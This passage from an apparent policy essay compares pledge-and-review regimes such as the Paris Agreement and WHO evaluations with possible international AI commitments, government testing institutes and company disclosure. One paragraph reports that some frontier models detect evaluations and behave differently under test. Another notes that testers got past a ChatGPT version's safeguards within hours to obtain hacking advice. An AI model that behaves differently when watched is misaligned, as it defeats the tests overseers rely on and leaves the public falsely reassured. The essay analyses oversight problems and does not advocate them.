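Next, other governments discuss the findings. Experts are good at helping states learn but put little political pressure on them, while governments can apply pressure but have other interests to protect. In the Universal Periodic Review, alliances affect how much pressure a state feels. Japan's allies, for example, might criticize it less, and it could dismiss criticism from a rival. Political criticism also makes officials less candid about their mistakes, which may be what other countries could learn from most. The ILO uses both kinds of review, but it is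 unclear from the research whether it gets the benefits of both.

The resulting recommendation may be too vague to use. A finance ministry can fund "get four weeks with each model" but not "strengthen model evaluation." The Paris Agreement also bars its reviewers from judging whether a country's pledge is adequate. Under the same rule, reviewers of AI pledges could ask whether Japan had tested the models but not whether testing for hacking alone was enough.

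Finally, someone in Tokyo has to act. Publishing the result helps, because groups at home can then use it, and so does follow-up. In the Universal Periodic Review, reviewers in the next round look at what a state did about the recommendations it accepted, which increases the pressure to carry them out. Reviews seem to have a cumulative effect, but Raiser and colleagues warn against expecting much from repetition, because more than 25 years of annual climate conferences had not produced enough progress.

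If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of the problems would lead to a changed policy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Did review change what states did?

Raiser and colleagues see no reason to expect the Paris reviews alone to have a major effect on national emission cuts. They think the reviews could help if public opinion, industry's position and the cost of clean energy also changed. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which review affected how much people pledged but often did not increase their contributions correspondingly.

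This verdict on Paris is a forecast, because countries' first reports under the new rules were not due until 2024, after Raiser and colleagues had finished their study. Raiser and colleagues also gave weak and strong studies equal weight, and none of the five systems they examined asks states to make pledges that become more ambitious over time. Still, the five include some of the world's best-established reviews, and there is little evidence that these cause large policy changes by themselves.

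Public health is a closer match to self-set pledges. The International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. By the first deadline, in 2012, only 42 of 196 states reported that they could, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2023). Two years later, only 64 did. Governments had been assessing themselves, and in 2015 they agreed to add voluntary outside assessments.

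The result was the Joint External Evaluation. A government asks the World Health Organization (WHO) for one and starts by assessing itself. According to *Joint External Evaluation*, a team of about 8 to 12 international experts then visits for a week and reviews 19 subjects, from laboratories to food safety, with officials. Each indicator gets a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The government then writes its own national plan, choosing what to promise after outsiders have told it what is missing.

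Many governments accepted this. By October 2022, 115 countries had completed an evaluation and 103 had published the report, according to *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies*, though only two of the 103 were in the Americas. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* (Elhakim, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 of the 22 countries in the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, which includes several states at war, as having completed one by August 2023. States will evidently let outsiders examine sensitive weaknesses if the review is voluntary and may lead to help.

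Uganda's experience shows that a country can struggle to follow through after the visit. It was evaluated in 2017 and launched a national plan with 264 activities two years later. *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan* (Nabatanzi, Bakiika and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2020 the country had found money for 40 percent of them and completed 9 percent. In 2021 officials assessed the country again and chose 72 activities for a single year, each with a named contact, a timeline and a proposed source of money.

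Uganda's overall score rose from 50 to 60 percent between 2017 and 2021. Of 49 indicators, 17 improved, 31 stayed the same and one fell. Some of the improvements were real changes in policy. Uganda amended a 1935 public health law and set up a national border health unit, and the evaluators had named both legislation and border posts as priorities. But the Covid-19 pandemic also brought money to the border posts, and Uganda gave itself the 2021 score.

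Sierra Leone had its evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic. Its self-assessed score for human health rose from 44 percent in 2018 to 57 percent in 2020, then fell to 51 percent under a stricter version of the test. Each year the government picked 52 to 73 activities from a plan estimated to cost $291 million, and it checked progress every quarter. Subjects without a strong funder, such as chemical accidents and food safety, fell behind.

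Money may explain part of what looks like learning. *Financial Assistance for Health Security* found that foreign funding was associated with better laboratories, legislation and staffing a year later, but had no measurable effect on surveillance or food safety. Neither country study compares its country with a similar one that had no evaluation, and many of the researchers worked for the ministries, the WHO or the funders. The evaluations probably helped governments decide what to do first if they already wanted to improve. This is a modest change in behavior, but the five older review systems offer few clearer examples.

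These WHO missions could bring in experts who had built laboratories and traced outbreaks elsewhere. AI policy lacks a comparable supply of outside experts. A team visiting a government's AI safety institute would find people who have tested models, but most people who have built them work for AI companies.

### Who knows what about frontier AI

A developer knows what data and methods went into a model, what its unreleased models can do, how its staff use them, and what went wrong along the way. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) says companies know much more than governments about their models' abilities, which competition leads them to keep secret. Weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Governments do know some things that developers do not, such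 as which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest for an attacker.

Britain has done the most to close the gap. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

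The United States, where most leading developers are, spends far less. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $15 million this year, part of it a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all its work under the Trump administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. If the United States devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

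Even AISI is tiny compared with the companies it tests. Leading developers employ thousands of people, and the largest technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in 2026. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Britain announced a new biosecurity program in October, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which AISI tests, offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is about three times AISI's regular yearly budget.

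Computing power affects what testers find as well as how many models they can test. AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An underfunded institute may therefore give false reassurance, which can be worse than no result.

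Testers also know less about a model than its developers do. AISI can often examine a model before its release, and it was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. But companies do not tell it how they train their models, so it has to judge the finished model by its behavior.

### What the international bodies add

Four international efforts pool what governments, researchers and companies know. The table shows how much each depends on companies.

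| | What it supplies | What comes from companies |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Shared test methods and joint tests | Access to closed models |
| International AI Safety Report | A regular summary of research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Much of the evidence on the newest models |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A yearly summary for all UN members | Much the same evidence |
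| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers' accounts of how they manage risks | Nearly everything |

The network has members in ten jurisdictions, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its members ran their first joint test in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they did not need any company's permission. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Institutes can learn this kind of thing from each other without a company's help.

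Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, summarizes evidence and does not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and gave it a similar task for a wider audience. Both groups can point out where companies' claims conflict with independent research, but neither can demand unpublished data. For a newly released model, the main source is often the developer's own system card, which describes the tests the developer ran and the risks it found.

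The Hiroshima framework comes closest to the reporting half of pledge-and-review, except that companies report instead of governments. The Group of Seven (G7) agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. About twenty organizations took part in the first round. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, so they are most useful for comparing what companies are willing to claim.

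These bodies mainly supply information about risks and companies. None reports regularly on what each government has done about its own promises, so a finance ministry that wanted to know whether Canada's approach to testing was worth its cost would have to ask the Canadian government.

### What dependence on companies does to learning

Most of the access described so far depends on companies' consent. AISI has no regulatory power. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The European Union is an exception, since its AI Act lets its AI Office demand documents from developers and evaluate models on the European market. Elsewhere, a company that dislikes an institute's findings can give it less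 time with the next model, so the institute has a reason to be tactful even if no one threatens it.

Companies can also choose which results to disclose. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If an honest tester finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20 percent to

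(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05, or 5 percent.

Suppose a company runs the same test but reports half of its alarming results as clean. A model with a clean report then has about a 13 percent chance of being dangerous. The company's alarming reports are still as believable as the honest tester's, because 80 percent of the models flagged are dangerous in either case. So a government can learn much more from a company's alarming reports than from its clean ones.

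Disclosure cannot solve the problem if the model behaves differently under test. If half of the dangerous models that would have failed a test pass because they recognize it, even an honestly reported clean result leaves about a 14 percent chance that the model is dangerous. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts such models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it a trade secret, which a court could fix by ordering disclosure. Some frontier models detect evaluations and adjust their behavior, and even full access to their weights and training records does not resolve this. Rost offers the broader pattern as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six cases.

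Governments withhold results too, partly for security reasons. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of the order, urging them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). NIST does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so some of the work remained visible, but other governments cannot learn from American test results that are withheld from them.

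People also move between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, was already an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft when he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". He had said he would give the pay to charity. An official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to anger it, though such moves don't show that anyone did the job badly.

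A government can hardly refuse to hire from industry, because that is where the expertise is. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. CAISI lost a highly respected specialist as a result.

Information about models also goes out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. So if a test reveals a danger in a closed model, a government may have about half a year to prepare before a freely available model poses the same danger. A review that collects reports every two years would be far too slow to give that warning. It could still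 help with slower questions, such as whether a reporting law works.

### What government testers have found

Public testing still has some value despite these problems. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff needed about six hours to get around the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking advice. AISI tells companies about the gaps it finds, and the companies try to fix them.

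The best evidence that government testing adds to what developers know is in the developers' own system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, according to Transformer. Companies have little reason to credit a government with discoveries they had already made themselves. Neither card lists any from CAISI, which has skilled staff but much less money. AISI can also work fast, and it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

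It is harder to show that such findings change what governments do. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the Trump administration restricted exports of Mythos and Fable. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. On that account, the review cycle failed at its last step, when the experts' findings should have informed the government's decision.

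In Britain, the testers are closer to policymakers. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September she became the institute's vice-chair and security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The October budget included the extra money for AISI and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. But the year's break-ins may explain this spending better than any test result. Two days before the government outlined its plans, organizations around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language.

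Governments also seem to learn from each other. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the next year. By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that partly resembled the British approach. The Australian case fits Hale's idea that early action makes later action easier, although Australia had also promised at the Seoul summit to join this work. In both cases, governments were copying an institution they could visit and whose results they could read, and formal review of pledges played no part.

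### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), an essay calling for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported.

An embedded evaluator could learn much that a visiting tester cannot. She could see a model during training instead of waiting until just before its release, when the company is under the most pressure to go ahead. She could also watch how employees used the model and hear about an accident the same week it happened. And she could compare the published system card with the test results behind it, which would make selective disclosure much riskier for the company.

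The evaluator would still be there because the company had invited her. How much governments learned would depend on who chose and paid her, whether the company could dismiss her, and whether she could report a danger to a government without asking permission. If she were bound by a strict confidentiality agreement, she might make the company safer without governments learning anything. American regulators station examiners inside large banks in a similar way, but those examiners work for the state and the bank cannot dismiss them.

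Legislation could make outside scrutiny less dependent on companies' goodwill. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from Representative Obernolte's office, includes sections on independent audits and whistleblower protection. According to Transformer, the draft would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Its sponsors had not introduced it by the summer, and it had lost most Democrats' support because it would override state AI laws. In the meantime, what other governments know about the inner workings of American companies will depend largely on what those companies and Washington let them see.

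## Ratcheting: raising pledges when AI moves faster than review

A government that depends on companies for its knowledge of frontier AI will probably promise little at first. That matters less if each later promise is stronger. Governments took this approach in the Paris Agreement, accepting climate pledges they knew were too weak and expecting to raise them every five years.

### The parts of a ratchet

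A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forward but not back. No single article of the Paris Agreement sets up a ratchet for pledges, but *The Paris Agreement in the 2020s* (Sachs, 2019) pieces one together from the five-year pledge cycle, the joint assessment of progress (the global stocktake) and the expectation that each pledge will go beyond the last. Countries are also supposed to use the stocktake when they write their next pledges. Defenders of the Agreement also count on a mechanism outside the treaty, in which early climate policies create companies, jobs and agencies, and the people who depend on them resist any retreat.

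Lawyers disagree about how firmly the treaty binds a country to its last pledge. Christina Voigt, whom Sachs quotes, argues that each pledge sets a minimum for the next, even for a country in a financial or political crisis. Sachs replies that the treaty has no penalties to stop governments from going below it.

The cycle has a logic of its own. Shortly before the Paris conference, Hale (2015), in *Ratchet Up*, recommended new pledges at least every five years, because governments that expect to meet again can make their next offer depend on what the others do now. Myerson's prisoner's dilemma shows why the length of the cycle matters. Two cooperating players get 3 each in every round. A player who cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in each later round, because the other player stops cooperating. Cheating therefore gains 2 now and loses 1 in every round afterwards. If a player values each round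 at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), and cooperation pays when

*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 2/3

Suppose a government values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit this year. With yearly rounds, *d* is 0.9 and cooperating is the better choice, but with five-year rounds *d* falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and cheating becomes the better choice. The longest cycle that sustains cooperation in this example is just under four years.

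Hale also wanted governments to promise never to lower their pledges, which is in tension with this argument. Players cooperate because they expect others to do less next time if they cheat. A government that has promised never to lower its pledge can punish a cheat only by refusing to raise it.

In theory, ratcheting depends mostly on interests, because they can make a higher pledge easier to adopt and a retreat harder. A deadline only makes officials write a document, and a stocktake only shows them how far the world has fallen short. Hale describes a loop, the political side of increasing returns, in which stronger policy leads investors to choose clean technology, and governments then find more support for the next policy and less opposition to it.

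### Three rounds of climate pledges

By October 2015, two months before the conference, more than 150 countries had published pledges. Countries were less punctual in later rounds. Dunne (2025) reported in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* that only 13 of the 195 parties met the third round's deadline of 10 February 2025, and that the latecomers accounted for 83 percent of global emissions.

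| Round | Parties that had submitted | Projected warming if governments keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More than 150 countries by October 2015 | 3.0–3.2°C (2016 estimate) |
| 2020–21 | 75 by the end of 2020, 180 by September 2023 | 2.6–2.8°C (2024 estimate) |
| 2025 | 13 by the deadline, 64 by September 2025, 128 by December, 154 by August 2026 | 2.3–2.5°C (2025 estimate), then 2.6°C (2026 estimate) |

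The end-of-2020 figure, about two parties in five, comes from the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC's) first synthesis of that round, and the later one comes from its *2023 NDC Synthesis Report*. The pandemic explains some of that delay, since it postponed the 2020 conference by a year. There was no comparable disruption in 2025. That November, as the COP30 conference approached, 53 parties submitted pledges, according to the UN Development Programme (UNDP), although more than 50 others put theirs off until 2026. A conference that other governments would attend evidently prompted more submissions than the February deadline had.

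The new pledges show some influence from the stocktake. Of the 64 parties that had submitted pledges by September 2025, 88 percent said its results had informed their pledge and 80 percent explained how, according to Hindustan Times' *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action*. But *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025), by the American think tank C2ES, found the influence inconsistent. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* that the stocktake happens only every five years and uses data about the past, which limits its use to officials drafting a target for the future. The pledges did become broader, with 89 percent of the parties setting targets for their whole economy, up from 81 percent in their previous pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report*.

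### How much of the change came from Paris?

Most of the warming estimates in the table come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose 2025 projection of warming under the pledges was 0.3°C lower than the previous year's. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the fall to a change in method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C, leaving a fall of about 0.1°C.

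A year later the projection had risen to 2.6°C. The gap between what governments had pledged and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow, largely because UNEP had removed the American pledge from its calculations, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The treaty's floor applies only to countries that stay in the treaty. The UN climate secretariat also lowered its estimate of how much the pledges would cut emissions by 2035, from 10 percent to 6 percent below 2019 levels. The earlier figure had included the American pledge and modeled pledges for countries that had not yet submitted any, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of 37 percent.

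Governments promise more when the deadline is far away. If they also met their long-term climate targets, most of which are for 2050, warming would be between 1.7 and 2.3°C, according to National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026).

Projected warming has fallen over the whole decade, but the size of the drop depends on which initial estimate is used. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives 3 to 3.5°C for the time when governments adopted the Agreement, while The Independent's *UN report* gives about 4°C. UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies, so the drop is between 0.2 and 1.2°C, whatever the cause.

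UNEP credits the Agreement with a key role, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Steven Herz, a lawyer at the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is much more doubtful. In *Paris is Not Enough*, he argues that India, Russia, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil could meet their first pledges entirely or almost entirely with existing policies. The European Union, the United States and China promised more, but Herz attributes the European pledge mostly to domestic politics, and the American and Chinese pledges partly to a deal in which the two countries announced their targets together. Hale, who is far more hopeful about Paris, also thought such bilateral deals played a decisive part in raising the 2015 pledges.

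Emissions data can't settle whether the Paris Agreement has worked, because nobody can observe a world without it. Still, pledges have risen less reliably than a ratchet should make them rise, and the strongest evidence of progress comes from technology. Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times faster than expected and solar power seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). The pledges probably contributed to that growth, but so did German, Danish and Californian subsidies from decades earlier.

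### Pledge and review in the laboratory

An experiment can supply the comparison that the climate record lacks. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 German students play a game for real money in groups of five. Each student held 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €20. Above 50, the probability of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

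Once a group has passed 50 chips, contributing another red chip costs its owner €1. The chip pays each member €0.05 and lowers the chance of losing €20 by 2 percentage points, which is worth another €0.40 to each. The owner therefore gets back €0.45, while the group as a whole gets €2.25. Each member is tempted to hold back, even though all five do well if everyone contributes everything.

The students first proposed a target for their group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced nonbinding individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either before contributing, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

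In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading before or after the contributions raised the proposed targets by about 13 chips, and pledges rose too. Contributions rose by at most 19 percent, in the version with grades at the end, and even this increase was of borderline statistical significance (*P* = 0.112). The average probability of catastrophe was 62 percent in that version and 84 percent without review.

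The timing of the grades also changed how students judged high pledges. Before anyone had contributed, students gave better grades to those who pledged more. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades, because many of them had not delivered. Applauding new pledges at a summit is similar to grading early, before anyone has had to deliver.

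Only 11 of the 39 groups contributed 75 chips or more. One or two members who gave very little in the first stage were almost always enough to ruin a group's chances, because the others then reduced their own contributions.

These results provide little evidence on whether pledges rise from round to round, since each group made only one set of pledges that counted. The students also had no voters or solar companies to answer to, and their costs did not fall as others contributed. The game therefore tested a target, a pledge and a review without the interests that are supposed to prevent backsliding, so Hale's theory would predict a small effect. Pledge-and-review has raised cooperation more clearly in another laboratory game, perhaps because it let players test their partners' willingness to cooperate without risk.

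### Fifteen doublings

Climate negotiators could choose a five-year cycle because their problem changes slowly. Global emissions in 2025 were within about 0.2 percent of those in 2024. AI is changing much faster. One common measure of its progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic (2026) estimated in *When AI builds itself* that this horizon was doubling roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR, which devised the measure, found a slower average of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

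If the horizon doubles every *h* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*h*) in *t* months.

| Time between pledges | Doublings at four months | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 3 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 6 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 years | 15 | About 33,000-fold | About 380-fold |

The five-year row illustrates the mismatch and is not a forecast. A model that handles 16-hour tasks today would, after 15 doublings, handle tasks that take a person more than 260 working years. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and nobody knows how long the trend will last. Handling longer tasks also does not translate directly into greater danger. But even the shorter review intervals in the table are long enough to cause problems.

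Suppose a government promises to test whether new models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert up to eight hours, the limit of the best model at the time. A year later, the best model can complete tasks that take an expert 64 hours, and the government promises to test up to 16 hours. The new pledge follows the rule that each pledge must exceed the last, but the tests now cover only a quarter of the range of task lengths the best model can complete, down from all of it. An AI ratchet would have to compare each pledge with current models as well as with the previous pledge.

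Late pledges would make things worse. Countries were still submitting pledges for the third climate round almost 19 months after its deadline. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 25-fold over that period.

Fast AI progress also weakens the argument from repeated play. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance each year that the AI race will be decided, after which cooperation no longer matters. It then values next year's outcomes at only 60 percent of this year's. In the earlier example, cooperation is then worthwhile only if governments meet again within about nine and a half months, so even yearly rounds are too far apart.

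Governments cannot review everything twice a year. Kustova and colleagues found that bottlenecks have already emerged in the climate review system, where nearly 200 countries report every two years and qualified reviewers are scarce. AI pledges would involve fewer countries, but the institutes that would review them are small. Legislation is even slower, and New York's frontier AI law, for example, will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. A six-month cycle would suit commitments that an institute can change by itself, such as which tests it runs, but legal duties need a longer one.

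The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a milder form of this problem. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, none of which used generative AI. Rost describes a procedure the FDA created for devices that keep changing after they go on sale, under which manufacturers plan the changes in advance. This works because most of the devices are narrow systems that FDA reviewers can still assess. Governments could also tie AI reviews to events instead of dates, though someone would have to choose the events.

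### Retreats and advances

AI pledges have no common unit, unlike emissions cuts, where 40 percent is clearly stronger than 30 percent. People can therefore disagree about whether a new AI commitment is a step up or down, though some changes have been clear.

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the American government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He did not need Congress to do so because Biden had imposed the requirement by executive order. No international pledge required the United States to keep the order or explain what would replace it.

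The summits weakened their commitments more quietly, as severe risk became less prominent in their declarations between Bletchley in 2023 and Paris in 2025. Each host started a new text, so nobody had to delete an old promise in front of the others. The safety institutes lasted better, which suggests that an organization with staff and a budget is harder to abandon than a sentence in a declaration. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 but continued to test models.

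Anthropic's retreat is the most instructive because the company had built its reputation on safety. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The same revision added disclosure commitments in the form of risk reports and published safety roadmaps.

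The timing of the costs may explain why. Suppose a reporting system costs 10 units to build and 1 unit a year to run. Once it exists, abandoning it saves only 1 unit a year, because the first 10 are already spent. A pause causes no losses until it begins, but then the losses recur every month and grow as rivals pull ahead. A government can therefore have somewhat less reason to drop a commitment after paying most of its costs upfront, while a promise to pause becomes more tempting to drop just when it starts to matter.

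Most movement in the other direction has been of the first kind. California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports took effect in January 2026, and New York will require developers to register from November. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators. These steps are real, but the evaluators' access is still a company promise, and New York's law is weaker than the bill its legislature first passed.

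Scheduled review produced none of these advances. State legislators acted on their own timetable, and the companies gave outsiders access after the summer's break-ins. The Seoul deadline came closest to a working ratchet. It prompted a cluster of company safety frameworks just before the French summit, much as COP30 prompted a cluster of climate pledges. But the Seoul agreement set no date for a second, stronger version, so it produced only one round of frameworks.

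### Who would defend an AI commitment?

A large industry has a reason to defend climate policy, because people who make or install solar panels, for example, lose money when a government abandons its targets. World spending on climate measures averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, 32 percent more than in the previous two years. Geo News attributes the growth mainly to private investment in areas such as renewable electricity and electric cars.

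Even this industry could not prevent the American reversal. The Trump administration ended tax credits for wind and solar projects and ordered coal plants to stay open longer. American emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, 70 percent of the combined increase among all countries whose emissions grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). Every other top-20 economy reduced its emissions or slowed their growth. Such interests make retreat less likely, but a government that is determined enough can override them.

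AI safety has nothing of comparable size. A solar company can grow by taking customers from coal, but potential defenders of AI safety, such as auditors, need business from the AI companies they would restrain.

Auditors would still be useful allies. If a law required every large developer to have a yearly audit, audit firms would hire staff for the work and would lobby against repeal. They would have less reason to want demanding audits, because developers could choose a more lenient auditor. Testing firms are in much the same position, although some might gain from stricter rules that only skilled testers could meet. A nonprofit such as METR can be more independent, but it lacks an industry's revenue and workforce.

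Safety institutes have budgets and expertise, and other public agencies use their results. A security service that relies on an institute's warnings about new hacking tools may object if a finance minister tries to close the institute. The institute itself can hardly campaign against the government it works for. Even the British institute is small enough that a determined minister could cut it without much public notice.

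Developers already bound by rules may be the strongest defenders of those rules, out of self-interest. A company that has paid for a safety framework and a reporting system gains little if a government repeals the duty, and may benefit if its rivals have to bear the same cost. Medical device makers supervised by the FDA have a similar reason to oppose a rule that would let unexamined products into their market.

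Companies would probably support equal rules more than strict ones. A developer that faces different duties in California, New York and Europe saves money if one standard, even a weaker one, replaces them all. Representative Obernolte's draft pairs an audit requirement with an override of state AI laws. Companies could defend that trade for years and still oppose every attempt to raise the standard.

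## National security framing and pledges between rivals

Intelligence services and defense ministries can defend a commitment with far more money and influence than auditors can. They take an interest in frontier AI once their government sees it as a source of national power, as the American government did by 2026. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, promised that the United States would "win the AI race". New India Abroad reported that he told a congressional committee he had come to speak "about survival".

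### What changes when AI becomes a matter of national power

Officials who see AI as a matter of national security classify information they would once have published, because a rival might use it. Critics of the policy risk being called disloyal. Ministries for science or consumer protection lose influence to the security services. In the United States, though, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the economic side of the State Department run much of AI policy toward China. Officials there have kept their influence by treating economic policy as part of security.

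A rival's loss also starts to count as a gain. In a simple model, a government's payoff from a deal is

own gain − *k* × rival's gain

where *k* is how much the government minds its rival's gains. At 0 it does not care, and at 1 each unit the rival gains hurts it as much as a unit of its own helps.

Suppose the United States and China could exchange methods for testing models. The United States would gain 3 units of safety and China 5, because China would be learning from the country with the more advanced models. The American payoff is 3 − 5*k*, where *k* is the weight the United States gives to China's gain, so it refuses if its *k* is above 0.6, even though the exchange would make both countries safer. If each side gained 4 units, both would agree at any *k* below 1. Rivals can therefore agree more easily on equal exchanges than on unequal ones. When *k* is 1 for both, one side's payoff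 is the negative of the other's, and no deal can leave both better off. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a government with so short a lead may give its rival's gains a high weight.

Secrecy weakens mobilization, because journalists and campaigners cannot tell whether a government kept its pledge if the evidence is classified. Legislators on an intelligence committee may see the evidence but be unable to discuss it in public. But security agencies can apply pressure without a public campaign, because they attend the meetings where ministers settle budgets. An agency that fears the theft of model weights can keep asking for better protection year after year, though it is less likely to ask for whistleblower channels.

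Governments cannot converge on a threshold that is kept secret from them. But rivals who barely talk may need focal points more than friends do, like the opposing commanders in Schelling's example, who could not negotiate a boundary and settled on a river. The focal point has to be simple enough for each side to recognize without revealing its secrets. "A human makes the decision" might qualify, but a detailed score on a classified test would not.

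Treating AI safety as a national security matter makes it easier for allies to learn from each other and harder for rivals to do so. A security agency may have intelligence about likely attackers, knowledge about weapons that companies lack, and legal authority to demand information. It can share results with trusted allies that it would never publish. But rivals, most poorer states and independent researchers don't see those results, and the researchers might have found a mistake in them. Some results are also dangerous to share, since a list of ways a model can break into a power grid is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

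Ratcheting, which requires each new pledge to be stronger than the last, may work better for the wrong commitments. A government that fears a rival can easily promise more spending or more chip factories, but not more restraint. If its pledges are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the new one is stronger.

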